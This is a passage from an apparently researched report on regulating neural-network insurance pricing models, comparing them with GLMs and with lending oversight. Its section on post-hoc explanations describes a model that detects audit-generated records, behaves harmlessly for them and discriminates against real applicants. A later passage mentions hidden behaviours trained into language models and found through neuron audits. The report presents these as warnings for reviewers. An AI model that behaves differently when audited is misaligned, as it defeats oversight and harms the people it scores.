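If the values for ages 30, 31 and 32 are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.10, this term is 0.12. If they are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16, it is zero, because a straight line has no bend, however steep it is. The modeler chooses the penalty's weight. On artificial data with known curves, Laub and colleagues found that smoothing removed some real turning points when noise was low and left the curves too jagged when noise was high.

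Once a constraint forces a plot to match the direction the insurer expects, the plot is no longer evidence for that direction. If an insurer prevents the predicted cost from falling as a roof ages, the filed curve will rise or stay flat even if older roofs in its data had fewer claims. A reviewer should also ask for the unconstrained curve. If the two curves are close, the constraint has only removed noise. If they differ a lot, the insurer has replaced its data with an assumption, which may be reasonable but needs its own justification.

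### How much accuracy the networks add

Holvoet and colleagues compared GLMs, boosted trees and networks on car insurance data from four countries. They divided each dataset into six parts and tested every model six times, each time on a different part that it had not trained on. They trained each network three times and averaged the errors, because a network's results depend partly on its random starting weights.

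For the number of claims, they measured error with the Poisson deviance. For a customer who makes y claims when the model predicted m, it is

2 × [y ln(y / m) − (y − m)]

with the first term equal to zero when y is zero. If the model predicts 0.10 claims, the deviance is 0.20 for a driver with no claims and 2.81 for a driver with one. Most of this error is luck. If every driver had a true claim rate of 0.10 and a model knew it, the average deviance would still be about 0.474. A model that overestimated every rate by 20% would score about 0.478, which is only 0.7% higher. Small percentage differences in deviance can therefore go with large differences in price.

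Averaged over the six test sets, the errors were:

| Country | Policies | GLM | Boosted trees | Plain network | GLM with flexible correction | Trees with flexible correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 67,856 | 0.3745 | 0.3740 | 0.3755 | 0.3730 | 0.3726 |
| Belgium | 163,212 | 0.5319 | 0.5300 | 0.5327 | 0.5294 | 0.5288 |
| France | 668,897 | 0.2443 | 0.2407 | 0.2407 | 0.2421 | 0.2394 |
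| Norway | 183,999 | 0.2701 | 0.2701 | 0.2718 | 0.2701 | 0.2701 |

A plain network did worse than the GLM in three of the four countries. The best model, boosted trees with a flexible network correction, had an error 0.5% lower than the GLM's in Australia, 0.6% lower in Belgium and 2.0% lower in France. It only matched the GLM in Norway, where the data contain just four variables. Adding the network correction to the boosted trees reduced their error by at most 0.5%.

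The version that would be easiest to file improved the least. When Holvoet and colleagues fixed the weights and added the correction to a GLM, the error fell by less than 0.2% in every country except Australia, where it rose very slightly. In principle the network could have learned the same prices in either version, so flexible weights probably help by making training easier.

No model was consistently best at predicting the size of claims. On the French data, the plain network had the lowest error of all seven models on one test set and the highest on another, 22% above the GLM's. Far fewer customers make claims than hold policies, so a network has less data to learn from.

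*Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?* (Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2026) compared a newer, pretrained network called TabPFN with a GLM on French and Belgian car policies, with mixed results. TabPFN's developers trained it on millions of artificial datasets, so an insurer doesn't fit it to its own claims. Instead, the insurer feeds in its past policies along with the new customers, and the network returns predictions. The GLM predicted the number of claims better than either version of TabPFN in both countries. For the size of claims, TabPFN had lower errors than the GLM in France, and its newer version had a very slightly lower error in Belgium.

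Part of TabPFN's difficulty is that it has no built-in way to handle the length of a policy. A GLM assumes that a driver insured for half a year will have half as many claims as one insured for a full year, whereas TabPFN has to learn this from the data. It also provides no coefficients, and reproducing one of its prices would require the network and all the past policies it used. The study's comparison with trees is less informative because Deprez and colleagues used boosted trees with fixed settings. On the French data, those trees had an error 16% higher than the GLM's, although the tuned trees of Holvoet and colleagues beat their GLM.

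Some networks benefit more than others from larger datasets. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, which uses about 4.5 million records from a car insurer, all the models improved with more data, but TabM improved fastest. TabM combines many slightly different small networks into one and averages their predictions. Each doubling of the data removed about a quarter of its remaining avoidable error. By the fitted curve, going from 225,000 records to 4.5 million lowers its total error by about 1.6%. Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, gained little from being made larger unless the modeler changed their design or gave them an extra training task. The study leaves out boosted trees, so it doesn't establish whether TabM would beat them at that scale.

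Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has a working party on the subject, but as of February 2026 it had not published its comparison of neural networks with boosted trees. *Neural Network Framework* (MacDonnell, 2026) describes tests on simulated claims for reserving, which means estimating how much an insurer still owes on claims that have already happened.

### Filing a simpler copy

An insurer can also use a complex model to design its rating plan and then file only the plan. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté describe this method in *When stakes are high* (2020), and Holvoet and colleagues apply it to boosted trees with a flexible network correction. The method computes partial dependence for every variable and pair of variables, then groups values with similar predictions. If predicted claims are about the same from age 35 to 52, those ages become one level of the rating plan. The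 method then fits an ordinary GLM with these groups as its variables and selects the combination that scores best on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalizes extra terms.

The resulting surrogate is a real GLM with real relativities, and it sets the prices that customers pay. A reviewer can check it like any other. It also keeps only part of the complex model's advantage. On the test set that Holvoet and colleagues used for this comparison, the errors for the number of claims were:

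| Country | GLM built directly | Surrogate GLM | Full model | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.3817 | 0.3805 | 0.3782 | 34% |
| Belgium | 0.5314 | 0.5308 | 0.5279 | 17% |
| France | 0.2761 | 0.2738 | 0.2695 | 35% |

The surrogate's improvement over the directly built GLM was statistically significant only in France. The French surrogate was also more complex, with eight variables and nine interactions compared with six variables and no interactions in the directly built GLM. For claim size, the surrogate had a lower error than the directly built GLM in Australia but a higher error in Belgium and France.

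The surrogate differs more from the full model for unusual customers than it does on average. Holvoet and colleagues compared predictions for three French drivers. For the low-risk driver, the surrogate predicted 0.020 claims and the full model 0.021. For the medium-risk driver, the figures were 0.106 and 0.101. The high-risk driver was a 72-year-old with a bad claims record and a nearly new car, living in a densely populated neighborhood in Corsica. The surrogate predicted 0.361 claims for this driver, 30% lower than the full model's 0.519. If claims cost $2,000 on average, the two models' predictions of this driver's annual claims cost would differ by $316.

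Nobody knows which figure was closer to the truth for that driver, since very few customers have that combination of traits. But an insurer that files a surrogate should report such gaps, because the full model's accuracy on a test set is not evidence about the surrogate's prices. Any error in the plots used to build the surrogate also carries over into it, including error that arises when partial dependence averages in predictions for customers who could not exist.

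### Whether readable models cost accuracy

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterward. As Laub and colleagues summarize her argument, a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model and may misrepresent it. Rudin also disputes the usual reason for using black boxes, which is that they predict better. She holds that an interpretable model can do about as well when the data are well prepared and the variables are meaningful, and that it may be more accurate because its builders can see and correct its mistakes. Laub and colleagues add that a developer can deliberately train a model so that post-hoc methods miss what it does, which matters to a regulator who relies on the developer's plots.

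Their own results support her. On the Belgian data, the additive model predicted the number of claims better than a GLM, boosted trees, LocalGLMnet and a plain network. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.3788, compared with 0.3803 for the GLM, which is an improvement of 0.0030 in deviance (twice the difference in log-likelihood). On the same data, the best black box built by Holvoet and colleagues improved on their GLM by 0.0031. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the two studies split the data differently and built different GLMs, and Laub and colleagues used a single test set. Still, the additive model, which an insurer could file as seven curves and five surfaces, gained about as much over its GLM as the black box did.

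Their tests on artificial data are weaker evidence because they generated the claims from single-variable and two-variable effects only, so a model restricted to such effects was bound to do well.

Those who think explainable models sacrifice meaningful accuracy can point to the French data, which cover more policies. There, the best black box reduced the GLM's error by 2%, and the surrogate recovered only about a third of that reduction. They can also argue that small gains matter in a competitive market, since an insurer that charges $551 to drivers who cost $518 can lose them to a competitor with a better model. Laub and colleagues themselves suggest that adding a fully flexible network to their model might make it more accurate.

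The competitive argument is a good reason to replace a crude GLM, but not to choose a black box over an additive model that finds the same interaction. For car insurance with a dozen or so variables, the evidence supports Rudin. A network that nobody can interpret improves on tuned boosted trees by half a percent or less, and an insurer that wants more than a GLM should try an additive model first. Given the French result, additive models may still lose meaningful accuracy on larger datasets. A direct test of one against TabM and tuned trees on several million policies would do most to settle that question.

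Rudin's argument is harder to apply to photographs, whose pixels mean nothing on their own. Laub and colleagues point out that an additive model can give an image its own network and keep its contribution separate from those of the other inputs. A reviewer could then see that a photograph of a roof raised the premium by 20%, but not what in the photograph caused the increase.

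## Which filing requirements an opaque neural network can meet

An insurer can supply much of what a reviewer needs to check a neural network, even if nobody can explain what in a photograph raised a premium. For example, a vendor's network might score each roof from 1 (good) to 5 (bad) by computing an unrounded number, such as 3.62, and rounding it to the nearest level. The insurer uses the score as a rating variable, with relativities of 1.00, 1.05, 1.12, 1.25 and 1.40 for the five levels. If a house would cost $2,000 to insure with the best score, moving from level 3 to level 4 adds $260 to its premium.

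The NAIC's tree appendix is the most useful list to try on this network because it covers models that have no coefficients. However, the NAIC tells reviewers not to use it for other types of model, and warns in a related appendix that the items there may need "deeper adaptations" for a different kind of model. The table applies ten of the requirements to the roof network.

| Requirement (item, level) | Verdict | What the insurer would supply |
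|---|---|---|
| Data sources (A.1.a, level 1) | Transfers as it stands | Who took the photographs, when and where, and who labeled the training roofs |
| Validation on held-out claims (B.4.a, level 1) | Transfers as it stands | Predicted and actual losses at each score |
| Sample records (B.4.f, level 2) | Transfers as it stands | 5 to 10 photographs with their scores |
| Comparison with the old model (B.5.a, level 2) | Transfers as it stands | Accuracy of the rating plan with and without the new score |
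| Data dictionary (B.3.a, level 1) | Transfers if rewritten | Labeled test images and error rates by roof type |
| Sensitivity to small changes (C.7.b, level 3) | Transfers if rewritten | Perturbation tests on whole photographs |
| Full documentation (C.9.d, level 1) | Transfers if rewritten | Frozen weights with a cryptographic hash, and a reference implementation |
| Consumer correction of errors (C.7.h, level 1) | Transfers if rewritten | The photograph, its date and a way to dispute the score |
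| Plot per variable (B.3.d, level 1) | Does not transfer | A plot for the score, but none for the 750,000 numbers in a photograph |
| Rational explanation (B.3.d, level 1) | Does not transfer | A reason why bad roofs cost more, but none for why the network called this roof bad |

The items that transfer unchanged concern the network's inputs and outputs, so the reviewer doesn't need to understand the steps in between. These items are not enough by themselves. A group of houses can have the losses the network predicted even if it misread some of them, as with the stained roofs described earlier. An insurer can also truthfully write that worn shingles leak, which justifies charging for a roof's condition but doesn't show that the score measures it.

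### Filing the network itself

A printout of a network's weights would be as complete as the if-else rules for a tree ensemble, but nobody could use it. The insurer could instead stop changing the weights and submit a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing even one weight produces a different string. Nobody can work backward from the string to the weights, so the state can publish the string while the vendor keeps the file. If a customer disputes a bill two years later, the examiner asks the vendor for the file, computes its hash and checks that it matches the one on record.

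The state also needs a reference implementation, a program that takes a photograph and returns the official score. The filing would name its software versions and numerical settings. The program has to include preprocessing steps, such as cropping and resizing, because the same weights can give different scores to two crops of the same photograph. The insurer would hash the program and the stored photographs too. An examiner can check that the insurer used this network by rescoring the photographs behind a sample of bills.

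### Why two computers can score a roof differently

The same network can give different answers for the same photograph because computers round as they add. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run many networks, split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes an AI training run that outsiders can check step by step, distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting exactly the same result on different hardware. A vendor's network may return the same score every time on the vendor's machine but a slightly different one on the state's machine.

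Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how often such differences change a decision. They had a language model with four billion weights classify 204,204 records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, the model made the same decisions on three different GPUs as with more precise 64-bit arithmetic. A faster setting called TF32, which keeps fewer digits, changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another, and the two sets only partly overlapped. Some widely used software turns TF32 on by default, so a filing that names the software but not the setting is incomplete.

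Companies also compress networks to make them cheaper to run, and this has a larger effect. An 8-bit version of the same model changed up to 4.1% of the decisions in one dataset. With a larger model, the 8-bit version selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and passed a fairness test by sex that the 32-bit version failed. Most of the improvement in fairness disappeared when both versions selected the same number of people, so Zhang and Chu do not conclude that the 8-bit version is fairer. An insurer that validates a 32-bit network but prices customers with an 8-bit copy has filed evidence about a different model from the one it uses.

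Compression can also make results easier to reproduce. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested image classifiers on small computers with ARM processors, the type used in most phones. When they changed only the software component that did the arithmetic, a small 32-bit network's numerical output changed for all 1,000 test images, but its predicted labels stayed the same. An 8-bit version that used whole numbers gave identical output on every device they tested, because whole numbers have the same sum in any order. But converting the network to 8 bits changed 2.7% of its labels, and converting two larger networks changed 8.0% and 6.8% of theirs. The method can also fail on some x86 processors, the type in most servers, because they cap intermediate sums that grow too large. *Verde* (2025) describes another solution,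 a software library that makes different hardware perform the operations in the same order.

A state that doesn't require identical digits needs a tolerance, the largest difference it will accept from the reference implementation. For the roof network, it might allow 0.001 on the unrounded score. The tolerance alone is not enough, because a roof could get 3.4996 on one machine and 3.5003 on another. Those scores differ by only 0.0007, but they round to levels 3 and 4, and the owner's bill differs by $260. If scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, about 0.2% of houses are within 0.001 of a cutoff. The state could use the reference implementation's level for these houses and require the level to match for all others.

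The insurer could also avoid the jump by drawing a straight line between the relativities. A score of 3.5 would then get a relativity of 1.185, halfway between 1.12 and 1.25. The same numerical difference would change the bill by 18 cents.

The right tolerance depends on the network, so the insurer should run its test photographs on several machines before proposing a tolerance. In the 32-bit test by Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, the two outputs agreed in the first 15 of 23 binary digits on average, but in only the first three in the worst case.

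### Testing whether the network can read a roof

A reviewer would learn nothing from a data dictionary of pixel values, so the closest substitute is evidence that the network reads photographs correctly. The insurer could send inspectors to a random sample of houses and report how often the network was wrong.

The insurer should report errors by roof type, because an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one type. Suppose the sample includes 1,000 sound asphalt roofs and 100 sound tile roofs, and the network wrongly rates 40 of the asphalt roofs and 15 of the tile roofs as bad. The overall error rate is 5%, but the rate for tile roofs is 15%. With only 100 tile roofs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, so a state with many tile roofs should ask for a larger sample of them. The inspectors need to visit the houses, since someone who labels roofs from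 the photographs may mistake a stain for damage, just as the network does. The state should also keep some of the images secret from the vendor so that it can't train its network on them.

Under item C.7.b, the reviewer asks whether a small change in one characteristic can cause a large change in premium. The NAIC suggests comparing adjacent levels of a variable, such as roofs that are 15 and 16 years old. That doesn't work for photographs, because two real pictures of a house never differ by only one pixel. A perturbation test instead changes the whole picture in ways that shouldn't affect the score, such as rotating it, brightening it or replacing it with one taken a week later. The insurer reports how many scores change and the largest effect on a premium. If rotating the picture changes the scores of 3% of roofs by one level, those owners' premiums depend on which way the aircraft was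 flying, by up to $300 a year.

The test also needs to include changes that should affect the score, such as missing shingles, because a network that gave every roof the same score would be perfectly stable. Sensitivity is currently a level 3 item, and the insurer describes a test only if it has run one. Level 1 would make more sense for an image network, since the reviewer has no coefficients to examine.

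A homeowner can confirm that a photograph shows her house, but the network may still have scored it incorrectly. A rewritten item C.7.h would let her see the photograph, its date and the score, and then send newer pictures or ask for an inspection. The insurer could use these disputes to find errors, although few people will complain about a score that is too favorable.

### Why post-hoc explanations are weak evidence

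The usual substitute for the plots and the rational explanation is a post-hoc explanation, such as the heat maps in the NAIC's 2025 checklist. It is risky, for several reasons, for a reviewer to conclude from a highlighted patch of missing shingles that the network is working.

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their rankings of the inputs was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). The paper cautions that many methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. This is a fair defense of the methods, but it doesn't help a regulator who lets insurers choose among them.

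An insurer may be able to choose among several explanations even if it uses only one method. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this choice for explanations that name a change that would have led to a different result. For example, a roof might get a better score if its owner removed some moss, or if the neighbor cut down a tree that shades it. Both explanations may be true, but the insurer would probably prefer to give the one about moss.

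A company can also design a model to deceive the method, as Laub and colleagues warn. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) attacked two popular methods that alter a record and observe how the prediction changes. SHAP estimates Shapley values this way. Many of the altered records, like the earlier swimming pool without its fence, are unlike any real case, so a model can learn to recognize them. Their model discriminates when it processes real people's records and follows a harmless rule when it detects an altered one. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), this fooled both methods on income and recidivism data with little loss of accuracy. The survey also cites a proof that such deception remains possible when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting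 the model.

Better tests may catch some of these attacks. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack with models that based every decision on a protected trait. Its measure of explanation quality, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. Such tests may still miss new attacks.

Explanations can mislead even when nobody intends them to. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that several kinds of method can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A reviewer could easily test for this by asking for heat maps from a copy of the roof network with random weights. If these look much like the filed maps, the filed maps are not evidence of what the network learned.

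An accurate explanation may also depend on which type of model the insurer chose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could differ substantially in which variables explained them. The explanations usually matched between models of the same type but often differed across types. Two insurers using different types of model could therefore charge a homeowner the same price and give her different reasons.

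### Retrained networks that treat people differently

An insurer that refits a GLM to the same data gets the same coefficients. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights, so retraining produces a different network. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects individual patients. They trained 50 copies of a network for each of the 20 combinations of five kinds of medical image and four network designs. The 50 copies in each set differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

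All but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best network in their group, yet they did not always give the same patient the same diagnosis. The copies disagreed on 1.2% of blood cell images in the best combination and 50% of breast ultrasounds in the worst. An image counts as a disagreement if even one of the 50 copies differed, so two randomly chosen copies would disagree less often. Some networks may also differ in true accuracy without the test detecting it, especially where there were few images.

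Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a rule that two copies of a network disagree about as often as each one is wrong, provided their confidence matches their accuracy. By this rule, if a roof network assigns the wrong level to 10% of houses, retraining it would change the level of about 10,000 houses in 100,000 without changing its accuracy. Some of those owners would pay hundreds of dollars more or less because of a random number. Freezing the weights makes each owner's score reproducible, but the choice of that network over an equally good one remains arbitrary.

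The problem is sometimes smaller. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models can agree about individual prisoners much more often than they would in the theoretical worst case. The study used interpretable models, so it is only weak evidence about image networks. It recommends giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the models. An insurer could do the same with roofs, but it would have to raise its base price to make up the lost premium.

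Lockfisch and colleagues prefer to use several networks and send cases to a human expert when the networks disagree. This suits insurance well. The vendor could train ten copies, average their unrounded scores and file the share of houses on which they disagree. It could freeze and hash ten networks as easily as one. The insurer would send an inspector to the houses where the networks disagree most. Each retraining should also come with a new dislocation analysis, even if the data and design stay the same and the state treats the change as a refresh.

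### Reading the network's neurons

With access to the weights, an examiner could also inspect the network's neurons, the individual units that make up its layers. If each neuron responded to one recognizable thing, such as rust or a missing shingle, the examiner could list what the network detects. Many researchers had given up on this approach because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers often trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, but a regulator would then have to audit that network too.

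Research published in late 2026 makes neurons look more promising. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that the share of easily interpreted neurons in an image network's last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100% after ordinary improvements to the network's design. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main job when their positive and negative responses are counted separately. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job.

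Other studies of language models support part of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model, given only the description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. That test used random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

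A neuron's automated description can still leave out something important. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But it describes one neuron whose automated description doesn't mention the name "John", even though the neuron adds that name to the model's output for both a password-cracking tool and a gospel writer.

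There may also be too many neurons to check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open language models. The smallest model in one family needed about 14,000 neurons for each word or word fragment to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, and the largest needed about 286,000. This is less of an obstacle for roof scores, because image classifiers can be much smaller than language models.

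For now, neurons are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models. An examiner might similarly find a neuron in the roof network that responds to crowded streets. She could switch it off and rescore 10,000 houses. If 1,200 scores changed, she would have good reason to think the scores depended on the neighborhood as well as the roof, and the state could send the insurer a specific objection.

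If the examiner found no such neuron, the network might still use the neighborhood in a way the descriptions missed. This kind of inspection therefore belongs at level 3 or 4, for cases where the error rates are already concerning. The examiner should also choose which neurons to test, because an insurer that chose them could leave out the one that responds to crowded streets.

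## Why filing works for insurance, and how lending compares

A lender could freeze and hash a neural network as easily as an insurer can, and could send a regulator the same error rates and perturbation tests. US lenders don't usually do this, because no regulator generally requires them to file the models they use to decide who gets a loan.

Whether such a requirement would work depends less on the model than on the conditions around it. Eight conditions help filing work in insurance. A premium is one number, and insurers calculate it from a fixed list of named inputs. Claims later show what customers cost. A statute sets a test for prices, and a regulator can refuse a price that fails it. Actuaries work under written standards. Models change slowly, and money can compensate for most of the harm from a wrong price.

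### What filing can't do without

Filing depends most on the claims that come in after a formula is in use, because they let a reviewer check how well the formula predicted losses. Without them, a reviewer could check only that the insurer followed its own formula. Hurricanes are too rare for this check, so Florida has experts inspect the hurricane models instead.

The reviewer also needs a legal test. Maryland was able to reject Allstate's plan as "unfairly discriminatory," even though the phrase is vague. Colorado has collected reports on how insurers govern their models without a test for racial differences in the results, so a regulator there can read a report and have no basis for objecting.

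The state's power to refuse a filing is essential too, although under use-and-file rules the state can exercise it after the new price takes effect. Without it, the filings would still be useful to journalists, but an insurer could ignore any objections.

The condition about inputs and outputs is stricter than it needs to be. To reproduce a decision, an examiner needs the stored inputs and a rule for deciding whether two outputs match. The input can therefore be a roof photograph, and the output can be a yes-or-no loan decision. Named inputs do make a model easier to explain, because a person can object to the use of "previous insurer" but not to one pixel among thousands.

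Slow model change matters mainly when a state reviews models before use. If a state takes 60 days to review a model that the insurer retrains every week, the model will have been retrained eight times before the review ends. A state that reviews models after they are in use can work from a complete record of versions.

How late a correction can come also depends on whether the harm can be repaired. An insurer can refund a driver it overcharged by $200, so a late correction does limited damage. But a refund is little help to someone who dropped her home insurance because of the price and then had a fire.

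### What actuaries' own standards add

The Actuarial Standards Board writes the standards of practice for US actuaries. Standard No. 12, on risk classification, calls for a demonstrated relationship between a risk characteristic and the expected outcome, such as cost. The version adopted in 2005 expressly does not require actuaries to establish cause and effect, which is why R Street could argue that the NAIC's early wording on causation went beyond the standard.

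Standard No. 56, on modeling, took effect in October 2020. Under it, an actuary checks that a model suits its intended purpose. If somebody else built the model, she makes a reasonable attempt to understand its basic operation, main sensitivities and limitations, and discloses how far she relied on it. She can therefore use a vendor's roof score without knowing what each neuron in the model does.

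These standards help, but filing could work without them. They bind actuaries, not companies, and the data scientist who trains the roof network may not be an actuary. They also leave most questions to professional judgment. They help mainly by making a named person subject to discipline for careless work. The people who build credit models don't belong to a comparable profession.

### How lending measures up

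| Condition | Does filing need it? | Consumer lending |
|---|---|---|
| One numeric output | Helps, but any output an examiner can compare will do | A score, then a decision and an interest rate |
| Fixed list of named inputs | Needs stored inputs; names help | Mostly credit-report facts, sometimes rent, employment or bank-account data |
| Later outcomes | Essential | Repayment records, but only for approved applicants |
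| Statutory test | Essential | Bans on discrimination, but no general rule tying price to cost |
| Regulator who can refuse | Essential | Examiners can act against a bank but don't routinely approve its models |
| Profession with standards | Helps | No equivalent |
| Slow changes | Needed for review before use | Slow for many credit scores, fast for fraud detection |
| Harm that money can repair | Helps | Excess interest, yes; a house lost to another buyer, no |

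The missing outcomes for rejected applicants are a serious weakness in lending. Suppose a model wrongly treats 1,000 people with short credit histories as bad risks. An insurer would overcharge the ones who stayed, see few claims from them and have the evidence to correct its mistake. A lender would refuse all 1,000 and never learn whether they would have repaid, and its tests on approved borrowers could still look excellent.

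Lenders also face a weaker legal test than insurers. Some states cap interest rates, but a lender below the cap generally doesn't have to show that its price reflects expected losses. The main federal limit is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans credit discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed its reading of that law in an April 2026 rule. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau took the position for the first time in nearly 50 years that ECOA does not authorize liability for disparate impact. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

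The rule took effect on July 21, and opponents are challenging it in court. The plaintiffs in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) include two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test models for bias. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Unless a court overturns the rule, a federal reviewer who found that a neutral variable excluded far more Black applicants would have less basis to object under ECOA than a year earlier.

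### Banks check their own models

US banking regulators expect banks to check their own models, and they examine how well banks do this rather than collecting the models. This approach is called model risk management. For fifteen years its main text was SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress.

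Under SR 11-7, the developers of a model that approved credit card applications documented its purpose, data and method, and the bank listed it in an inventory of its models. People independent of the developers then validated it. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists the three components of validation: judging whether the design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with outcomes.

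Suppose the model predicted that 200 of 5,000 new cardholders (4%) would default, and 260 did. If defaults were independent, chance would seldom move the count by more than about 28, so the validator would look for a fault in the model. But defaults rise together in a recession, so the validator would have to work out how much of the gap came from the economy.

A bank's validation file can cover much of what a rate filing contains. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also calls for a separate assessment of aggregate risk, which arises when several models share data, assumptions or methods. A state that reviews an insurer's filings one at a time can easily miss a weakness shared by all of that insurer's models.

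However, the bank keeps the file, and the examiners' findings are confidential. The bank also has more reason to avoid bad loans than to avoid refusing good customers. If a good account earns $500 and a default costs $6,000, the bank will notice every default, but the $500 it lost by refusing a good customer never appears in its accounts. The guidance is addressed to banks, so it may not cover a lender without a bank charter.

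On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with weaker guidance, SR 26-2. It keeps both the three components of validation and "effective challenge," meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing to get a model changed. But according to Management Solutions, it describes a model inventory as common industry practice and lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, with suitable controls.

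The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says its guidance will be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. It does not cover generative or agentic AI. The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

Critics of the NAIC's white paper said its guidance had in effect become law, which nobody could say of SR 26-2. Examiners can still act on unsafe practices and violations of law. But under policies the OCC (2026) revised after an August rule, they are to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about process and documentation. A missing validation report is therefore a weak reason to act unless the bank could lose a lot of money.

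Regulators have since given examiners more guidance on AI without asking more of banks. In November, the OCC issued a framework for reviewing banks' use of advanced AI, which Newsroom America describes as a resource for examiners and not a new set of expectations. State banking regulators had published their own account of how examiners may assess AI two months earlier, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

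Canada has moved in the opposite direction. Its federal financial regulator published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods. The regulator expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk and manage it from design to retirement. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. A federally regulated car insurer in Ontario will have to manage its pricing model under E-23 while the province reviews its rates, so a country can require both model risk management and filing.

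### Reasons for a refusal

Lending's other substitute for filing is an explanation to the applicant. Under ECOA and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and that saying the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough (NCLC 2026).

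Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. An insurance reviewer can ask for a rational explanation of such a variable, but this rule doesn't give a refused applicant the right to one.

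The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons from a points-based score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the passing score is 200 and an applicant gets 190:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against just passed | Shortfall against all |
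|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 42 | 60 | 2 | 20 |
| Card balances | 45 | 58 | 55 | 13 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 36 | 45 | 6 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 35 | 34 | 35 | −1 | 0 |
| Debt relative to income | 40 | 32 | 35 | −8 | −5 |
| Total | 190 | 202 | 230 | 12 | 40 |

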